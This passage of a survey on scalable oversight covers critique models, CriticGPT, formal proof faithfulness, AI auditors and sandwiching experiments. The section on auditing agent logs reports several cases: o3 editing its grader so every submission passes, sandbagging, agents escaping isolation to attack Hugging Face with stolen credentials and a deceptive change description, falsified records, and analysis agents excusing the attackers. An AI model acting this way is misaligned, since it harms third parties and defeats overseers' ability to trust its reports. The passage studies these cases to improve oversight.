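The later stages build on more people's work, so they should do better. To allow for this, the researchers counted a critique of critiques as five answers' worth of effort and compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

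| Task | Answer alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of answers, same effort | Vote of critiques, same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

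Accuracy rose at every stage. People judging critiques were also more confident than people answering alone, and faster on four of the five tasks. But their accuracy was only zero to four percentage points higher than that of a vote of the critiques, a gap of less than three questions at about 1.6 points per question. Most of the improvement seems to come from having more people's work to draw on. A fourth stage, added for English and mathematics, was 4.2 and 2.6 points more accurate than a vote of third-stage answers that took the same effort.

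Wen, Lou and colleagues then replaced the earlier human stages with AI models, using questions on which the models outperformed the participants. On hard mathematics problems, participants working alone got 43.8 percent right and the larger of two Qwen models got 63.3 percent. Participants who critiqued the model's answers reached 68.8 percent, and those who judged its critiques reached 70.3 percent. So people improved on a model that was better than they were, but one level further up their accuracy fell to 65.6 percent. Across two tasks and two models, this last level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations. The idea that each level is easier than the one before held up when people judged people, but not reliably when they judged AI.

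The experiment is also a fairly indirect test of the premise. The researchers measured whether people chose the right answer to an exam question, not whether they could tell a valid critique from an invalid one. The questions had a short list of possible answers, and the critics had not been trained to win approval, as they would be in the cycle.

Critics can also make the same mistake as each other. In a further test with only AI models, one small model saw two answers to each question and gave its own. It was right 55.5 percent of the time when only one of the two answers was right, and 1.1 percent of the time when both were wrong. Today's models are far more capable, but an evaluator who only reads critiques would have the same trouble if all the critics had missed the same flaw.

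### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a formal proof can rule out flaws. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Software such as Lean does the checking. Writing these proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Because software checks the proof, people don't have to read those lines to know that the conclusion follows.

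But somebody does have to read the conclusion. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives several plausible Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One of them is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

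*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. Its AI agent, built on GPT-5.2, translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations as valid code, but only 57.7 percent also satisfied two AI judges that the meaning was right. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the translations in this gap had real errors. Letting the agent revise its code using Lean's error messages increased valid translations more than correct ones, because nearly half of the additional valid translations had the wrong meaning.

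Newer models make far fewer of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 4 of the 54 rejected translations were wrong. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge, an older model that was now less capable than the models it was judging.

Just reading the statement of an advanced theorem is a lot of work. AI has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many volumes. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

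Physicists had a similar experience with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory behind the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed.

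A formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial and a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly. The model quietly found the right factors and returned a valid Lean proof. The same paper reports steps that differ between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and its formal version. The theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who wants to rely on the written steps still has to check them.

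### Arguments that people can only think about

Much of the work that developers hope to hand to AI can't be checked by running a test or verifying a proof. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of domain by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" domains, they use a clear measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what its results mean, but they can make predictions and run more experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating work fairly strong in normal science and pretty weak in conceptual research, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

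Alignment research includes plenty of conceptual work, and Carlsmith lists the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling as an example. A critique of such work may settle little. If a critic points out that the paper's induction argument depends on errors not building up, a reader can confirm this in a minute, but in 2018 reading the paper more carefully could not have shown anyone whether errors do build up. An evaluator who is shown a bug in a program can see both that it exists and that it does damage, but with a gap in an argument, they often have to decide how much it matters using the same judgment they needed help with.

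Evaluators may also all miss the same errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "fuzzy" tasks as those with no clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Splitting up the work may not help much. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it.

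Carlsmith is more hopeful about work at the level of top human experts, and suspects that AI systems could reach that level mainly through experimental research. They could then run many experiments to find which kinds of help make evaluators more accurate. Those experiments are harder to run in philosophy and similar fields, where people agree less about the right answers.

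## Critiques: models that point out flaws to evaluators

A critique is a written statement of a specific flaw in an output, such as a note that a function crashes on an empty list. Researchers have trained models more directly to write critiques than to give evaluators any other kind of help. Writing critiques is a natural first task because people can often confirm a flaw once someone points it out.

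### OpenAI's first critic

The model that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2022 summarized short texts. It received a passage and a topic, such as a story and its setting, and summarized what the passage contained on that topic. The same model also learned several linked tasks:

1. Answer the question, in this case by writing the summary.
2. Judge whether an answer has any flaw.
3. Write a critique that describes a flaw.
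4. Judge whether a critique is valid and helpful.
5. Refine the answer, with or without a critique to work from.

In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who does everything himself, and the last line identifies him as "Minecraft Steve". The answer gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, which anyone can check by reading the last line. The refined answer adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

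In each training round described earlier, the model learned by imitating the labelers' examples, without reinforcement learning. Nothing rewarded it for persuading people, so it had little chance to learn to write critiques that merely sound good.

To test the critic, the researchers prepared three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. Six other labelers then each looked for flaws in one summary, either alone or with help. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

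Labelers with help found about 50 percent more flaws. They criticized 78 percent of the model's own summaries and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while labelers working alone criticized 54 percent and gave an average rating of 5.6. Labelers with help took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down.

A labeler who sees eight suggested critiques may accept some bad ones, so the people who had written the misleading summaries checked the labelers' critiques. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without, with a margin of error of five points on each figure. The paper's introduction describes this as 50 percent more often, but it is about two-thirds more. The writers considered 71 percent of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73 percent when they didn't, so there was no real drop in quality. The number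 of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with it.

Most of the extra flaws were minor, and even with help the labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task also wasn't very hard, since labelers needed at most about ten minutes per summary and could have read the whole passage themselves.

The critic learned from the same pool of labelers that it then made more careful. This completed the first half of one round of the proposed cycle. The second half would be to train a new summarizer on the more careful grades. Saunders and colleagues didn't do this, but listed it as a next step.

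### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A model may recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. This makes it a much worse assistant, because the evaluator has no specific flaw to check and must simply trust the model's verdict. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured how much a model could detect and how much of that it put into words.

The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. To measure detection, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure critiques, they had the model criticize both answers, asked people how serious each valid criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious one. They then counted how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model. Choosing at random scores 50 percent on this measure, and choosing perfectly scores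 75 percent. In an invented example where detection scored 62 percent and critiques scored 58, the four-point gap would represent problems that the model detected but didn't usefully state.

On the summaries, detection did better than critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The researchers also tried four artificial tasks with known answers. Detection did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and on sets of reading questions. The gap may have narrowed with model size on most of these tasks, but the trend was the opposite on the reading questions. The researchers found no clear sign that larger models close the gap.

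Some problems with the measure make this result hard to interpret. Detection can rely on clues unrelated to the flaw. For example, a model might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor. Critiques have a different advantage, because a person throws out the invalid ones and the model gets credit for a lucky guess. For the summaries, people's judgments served as the truth, although the main experiment showed that people miss many flaws. The models were also from 2022, so the gap may be very different now.

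Some knowledge may be hard to put into words. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, give the example of a model asked for the most likely next word in a document. Its correct answer may rest on thousands of statistical patterns that it can't list, while another word is easier to defend. If critics only report flaws that are easy to explain, training on the resulting grades will leave the other flaws in place.

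### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. It also used RLHF, so contractors had to grade its critiques. That is difficult when a critique makes an obscure claim, or when it misses a bug that the contractor would also miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got around this by having contractors plant the bugs themselves:

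1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and describes it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times to check that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the edited code, noting whether each one catches the planted bug, leaves out anything serious, or includes invented bugs and nitpicks.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the critic trains on its scores.

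Grading is more reliable because the contractor knows about at least one real bug. In automated evaluations, critics trained without planted bugs did far worse. But planted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, so the researchers also tested the critic on bugs that contractors had found during ordinary grading. These are more natural but also easier to spot, since someone had already caught them.

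The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted for a review still each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs and 63 percent of the time on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. They thought that better human reviewers surely exist.

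In the team condition, a person started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. On the bugs from ordinary grading, the three arrangements compared like this:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. So the critic found most of the flaws, and people mainly helped by removing its false claims, which only works if they don't simply defer to the critic.

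Training the model to write critiques also helped. OpenAI's researchers estimated, by naive extrapolation, that a model without this training would need roughly 30 times as much computing power for its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

CriticGPT was also somewhat useful outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it flagged a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second person marked down only 6 percent of answers that had been rated flawless. The difference is partly due to selection, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but flagging is still useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

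The experiment did not test whether critiques lead to a better code-writing model, which is the result that matters most for the cycle. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the model, but training one model with critiques and another without them was too expensive. They noted that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If its mistakes were consistent, they could do more damage in training than the scattered human errors they replaced.

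### More flaws caught, more false alarms

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include an imaginary one. OpenAI controlled this with a search. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and the system kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of comments

where λ is a number that developers choose. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.1. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 3.2 to 2.6. With λ at 0.5, the long one wins by 4.6 to 4.0. Developers can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough without retraining it.

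The right setting depends on how well the evaluator rejects false reports. In another invented example, 100 programs are sound and 100 have one serious bug each. A cautious critic reports 60 of the bugs and makes one false report per program. A thorough critic reports 80 of the bugs but makes four false reports per program. The evaluator relies entirely on the critic, confirms every real bug it reports, and rejects a program after believing any report about it. The last column of the table is J from the discussion of grading errors, which here is the share of buggy programs rejected minus the share of sound programs rejected.

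| Evaluator and critic | Buggy programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 1 false report in 50, cautious critic | 61 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Believes 1 false report in 50, thorough critic | 82 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Believes 1 false report in 5, cautious critic | 68 | 20 | 0.48 |
| Believes 1 false report in 5, thorough critic | 92 | 59 | 0.33 |

The thorough critic gives a clearly better training signal with the careful evaluator but a worse one with the gullible evaluator, who has a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of believing at least one of four false reports. Looking only at buggy programs would hide this problem, because the gullible evaluator with the thorough critic rejects more of them than any other pairing.

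The evaluator's time also limits the choice of critic. The cautious critic produces 260 reports on the 200 programs, and the thorough one produces 880. At five minutes per report, checking them would take about 22 hours for the cautious critic and 73 for the thorough one, and an evaluator who has to rush through 73 hours of reports probably won't stay careful.

Unlike the critics in this example, real critics don't fool people at random, and nobody has measured the best setting. McAleese and colleagues wrote that to find it, a developer would have to run the whole process of grading and training separately at each setting, which was too expensive.

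Newer models catch far more errors than older ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on research papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. In February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in a set of papers with one error each. But the researchers measured how many reported errors were real only for Codex 5.5, the leading model when they chose it, so there is no matching false alarm rate for Codex 5.6 Sol.

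### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the invented example, the gullible evaluator rejects 92 buggy programs with the thorough critic. In 12 of them, nobody reported the real bug, and the evaluator rejects the program because of a bug that doesn't exist. Most experiments on oversight would count these 12 as successes, since they only record whether the final verdict is right.

Some reward models, a type of AI grader, also write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train them on whether they make the right choice, but with only two options, a model can often be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly chose the first, but it praised that answer's structure and called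 both answers factually correct, although a human critic had pointed out historical errors in the second.

The researchers found flawed critiques behind 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This almost never happened in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the main points of a human critique, so some of these may have made valid points that the person hadn't. However, on 49 examples they checked by hand, this comparison gave the right result about 92 percent of the time. Asking the same model whether a critique was correct gave the right result only 73 percent of the time.

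That is a good argument for collecting critiques from people as well as verdicts, but they are expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 comparisons, only 12,000 of which came with human critiques. From those 12,000, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of responses should cover. It then made such lists for the other 48,000 pairs and scored the reward model's critiques against them. The score is

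2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points that the critique gets right, u the number it leaves out, and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three of five points right and leaves out two scores 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of leaving it out, the score falls to 0.67.

The formula therefore also sets a trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms, and it penalizes a false statement more than an omission. But it only counts points on the list, so it doesn't penalize a completely invented flaw unless that flaw contradicts one of them. Reward models trained this way did better than those from competing methods on all seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. Here, people's critiques help train an AI grader that then works alone, whereas CriticGPT's critiques help a person who still makes the final judgment.

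To test whether an evaluator has found the actual flaw, researchers need to know where it is. Recchia and colleagues built five sets of long solutions and arguments in which experts had marked the errors:

| Set | Material | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered correct solutions and the researchers checked the changes |
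| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions, mostly ones GPT-4 got wrong | GPT-4's own answers, each reviewed by two clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Models argued for opposite answers and experts reviewed every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 very hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts made most of them subtler |
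| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into half of the programs and tests confirmed them |

Marking errors was hard for experts too. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could search the internet, yet each agreed with the official answer only 51 to 59 percent of the time. Neither clinician agreed with it on 97 of the questions, so the researchers left those out of their main results. In the programming set, reviewers found problems in half of GPT-4's arguments for the correct verdict.

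In early 2025, human experts still outperformed the best models on some of these tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the sets are probably most useful now for experiments in which a person or a small model judges a stronger model.

### Critics that are weaker than the model

If a critic has to be as capable as the model it criticizes, people will soon be unable to give useful critiques. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested whether a weak critic can still help. A strong model answered a question, a much smaller model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could suggest checking a boundary case or point out that the answer ignored a condition, without having to know the right answer.

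The share of correct first attempts rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on a test of following detailed instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on very hard science questions. A separate pair of models improved from 71.7 to 75.0 percent on 60 competition mathematics problems, a gain of two problems, although the critic could solve only 40 percent of them by itself.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the critiques, because the strong model got a second try only when it had a critic. Saunders and colleagues had compared revisions with and without critiques in 2022, and found that a model asked to improve its answer eight times without a critique, keeping the best version, did at least as well as one working from critiques. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused bad critiques, ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, most of the benefit on the science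 questions disappeared.

They then trained the strong model to answer as it would have with a good critique, and it improved over successive rounds. But they kept a critique for training only if the revised answer matched the known correct answer. This shows that a weak critic can produce useful training material when something else can verify the result, but leaves open whether anyone could pick out the good critiques on work that nobody can check.

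### Auditors that read agents' logs

AI agents produce long records of their actions and reasoning, and developers increasingly use other models to search these records for misbehavior. The task is the same as finding bugs in code, except that the flaw is in what the agent did and there is far more to read.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on logs that METR's reviewers had already labeled. Some logs contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a passing score, or sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly. In one case, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded it so that every submission would pass, and all the auditors caught it. When allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial,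 made by instructing a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning.

Whether a 5 percent false positive rate is acceptable depends on how common the misbehavior is. If agents sandbagged in 1,000 of 10,000 logs, an auditor that catches 80 percent of cases flags 800 of them, along with 450 logs without sandbagging, so 64 percent of its flags are correct. If agents sandbagged in only ten logs, it flags eight of them and about 500 others, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct. Someone would have to read all the flagged logs to find those eight, and the auditor would still miss the other two.

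Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but don't seem adequate where it's vital to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic supports them, though the estimate is fragile when misbehavior is rare. In the first example, the auditor flags 12.5 percent of logs. Subtracting the 5 percent error rate and dividing by 0.75, the difference between the two flagging rates, gives the true figure of 10 percent, and nobody has to work out which flags were right. With only ten bad logs, the estimate would more than double if the real error rate were 5.1 percent instead of 5.

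Checking real AI work is also messier than a labeled test set suggests. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR called these agents "often-unreliable".

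The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could, but a single message or line of reasoning rarely made sense without a lot of context. They had to defer to the agents much of the time.

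The analysis agents' mistakes were also biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the change. This is more serious than missing data, because a second opinion from another copy of the model made the account worse.

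About 5 percent of the attacking agents were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no specific sign that their analysis agents had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Some attacking agents had also falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although the cases the researchers found were small and obvious.

Each CriticGPT report pointed to a particular piece of code, and a contractor could spend most of an hour on one short program. The investigators mostly got summaries of material they had no time to read, which is much closer to the situation the cycle is meant for. They believed a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but without AI, an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

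## Testing the idea with non-experts and a stronger model

The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had no answer key, so they couldn't tell how many of their analysis agents' errors they had missed. Measuring that requires a model that outperforms the evaluator and someone else who knows the right answers. Such an experiment is possible as long as models are better than most people at a task but worse than the best experts.

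### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to use this period. Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people, hence the name "sandwiching". The less capable group then tries to get results from the model that are as good as the more capable group could get. Bowman and colleagues describe three roles:

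- **Non-experts** understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack knowledge or skills that it requires. They may question the model, train it, or have it criticize its own answers.
- **The model** has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably use it the way people want.
- **Experts** can judge the result, and do so only at the end.

The non-experts are not allowed to use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In one example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They can't ask a clinician or open a medical textbook, and they decide for themselves when the model is good enough. Clinicians then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision.

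People who supervise a model that surpasses every expert will have nobody to ask, and the rule puts the non-experts in the same position. If a clinician corrected them during the experiment, the result would only show that clinicians can supervise the model. The researchers use the experts' verdict at the end to learn how many mistakes got through, so they can change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to judge the result.

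One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching would produce anything new, because businesses have had the same problem for centuries. For example, when an owner who knows no law writes a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, it usually turns out worse than one written by an owner with legal expertise. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might require new ideas, but thought attempting it could help people find them.

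### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not train it, and answer keys took the place of experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant, trained with RLHF to be helpful, that often made mistakes. There were two sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **MMLU** consists largely of practice exam questions, from high school to professional level. Participants couldn't search the web.
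- **QuALITY** asks about texts of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question. The model had the whole text.

Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
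| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of people with model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat its best score by about ten points on both sets, and beat people alone by 18 and 28 points.

Participants described how they questioned the model. On the exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before bringing up the question itself, so that the model's opinion wouldn't sway them. They also restarted the conversation and asked about each choice separately, as a true-or-false question, to see whether the answers agreed. With the longer texts, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

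Cross-examination doesn't work if the model makes the same mistake every time. One question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. Across three conversations, the model praised democratic leadership, denied that laissez-faire leadership had produced the most, and denied that authoritarian leadership had. The participant chose democratic, but the right answer was authoritarian. Participants were also too confident on the exam questions. On the 84 questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99 percent confidence, that answer was right 81 percent of the time.

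The experiment showed that today's models and tasks can support this kind of research, which was its main purpose. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could supervise a more capable model. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising superhuman work would not have that feedback. It didn't seem to help participants much, though, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves.

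The researchers also left out one person from each group because these two had scored 84 and 89 percent without the model and so weren't really non-experts. This was reasonable, but it makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. They did not train a model on the assisted answers, so the experiment tested only the assisted-grading part of the cycle.

### Checking the model or filling its gaps

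A person can beat both their own score and the model's without evaluating a single argument. They just answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. Suppose they know a share k of the answers. The model is right on a share a of the questions they know and a share b of the others. Then

person with model = k + (1 − k)b

model alone = ka + (1 − k)b

and the person adds k(1 − a). The whole gain comes from questions they could have answered alone, and it disappears as the model learns what they know.

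A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the MMLU result. Someone who scores 57.2 percent on four-choice questions could know about 43 percent of the answers and guess the rest. If the model were equally accurate on the questions this person knew and the ones they guessed, the strategy would score 76 percent with the model's direct answers and 80 percent with its best ones. The participants scored 75 percent. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the same person would score only about two points higher than the model alone.

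Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found signs of this strategy in the original transcripts. On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they didn't message the model at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, so longer questioning doesn't seem to explain participants' success. But people probably also ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway, so the message counts are fairly weak evidence. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

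For QuALITY, the researchers found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. They argue that the strategy wouldn't have been useful there because participants couldn't read the whole text. The scores aren't enough to settle this, since the same rough calculation gives 72 to 77 percent and participants got 77 percent. But searching the text for a quotation is a real check, and could still work with a much better model as long as the evaluator has a source to search.

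### Two studies on questions that people couldn't answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on specialized questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75 percent of the time.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each without web access, first by themselves and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants got 55 percent right before the chat, barely better than guessing. Afterward, those who only chatted got 69 percent right, significantly less than the model alone. Those who also read the arguments got 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and the arguments seemed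 to help when the model was wrong.

In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model had gotten the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways, or both. This is encouraging, but participants would find fewer contradictions in a model that has consistent false beliefs or lies well.

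The second study gave people more time and better sources. It had 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks:

1. The participant reads the question and estimates the probability that each answer is right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that the model is right most of the time but not always. Half of them also see six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.
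3. They update their estimate, search the web for about 20 minutes without using AI, and give a final estimate.

People with the research questions got 73 percent right and people without them got 74 percent. Scores within each group varied so little that even a three-point benefit would probably have shown up. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75 percent, about the same as both groups.

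The research questions may just have been bad. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its research questions would point a non-expert toward the right answer. In the first wave of participants, the group with these questions did significantly worse than the other group. That difference disappeared in the second wave, which had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

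Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73 percent too, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held the others back, but the possibility is worth testing with a larger group.

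### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for, favor and remember information that supports what they already believe. In the second study, participants' average confidence in the model's answer rose after their web research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right.

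Some of this could happen to a perfectly rational person. Suppose a model's right answers contain five true claims each, and its wrong answers contain four true claims and one false one. An evaluator who is 75 percent confident in an answer checks three of its claims at random and finds them all true. The evaluator should now be 88 percent confident, although a wrong answer passes this check 40 percent of the time.

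But in the other 60 percent of cases, the evaluator finds the false claim and rejects the answer. Averaged over all the wrong answers, their confidence should fall from 75 to about 35 percent. Research should also lower, on average, the confidence that any evaluator has in wrong answers if they correctly judge how strong each piece of evidence is. The participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to supporting evidence or to a failure to find contradictions. But the study included only 12 wrong answers, so these answers may also have been unusually hard to refute.

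This is a serious problem for assisted grading, because the evaluator usually sees the work before checking it. Even if they don't, they may guess what a capable model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who must judge whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true, and who is inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things.

### How the two sets of results fit together

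The participants in the 2022 experiment had knowledge that the model lacked, or a text to check it against. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which non-experts would have little to contribute, so it isn't surprising that the gain disappeared. Their setting is closer to what the cycle is meant for. But they tested only simple forms of help, from models that are now very old and that, unlike CriticGPT, weren't trained to assist evaluators. Their results are good evidence that access to a capable model isn't enough, but very weak evidence that trained assistants wouldn't help.

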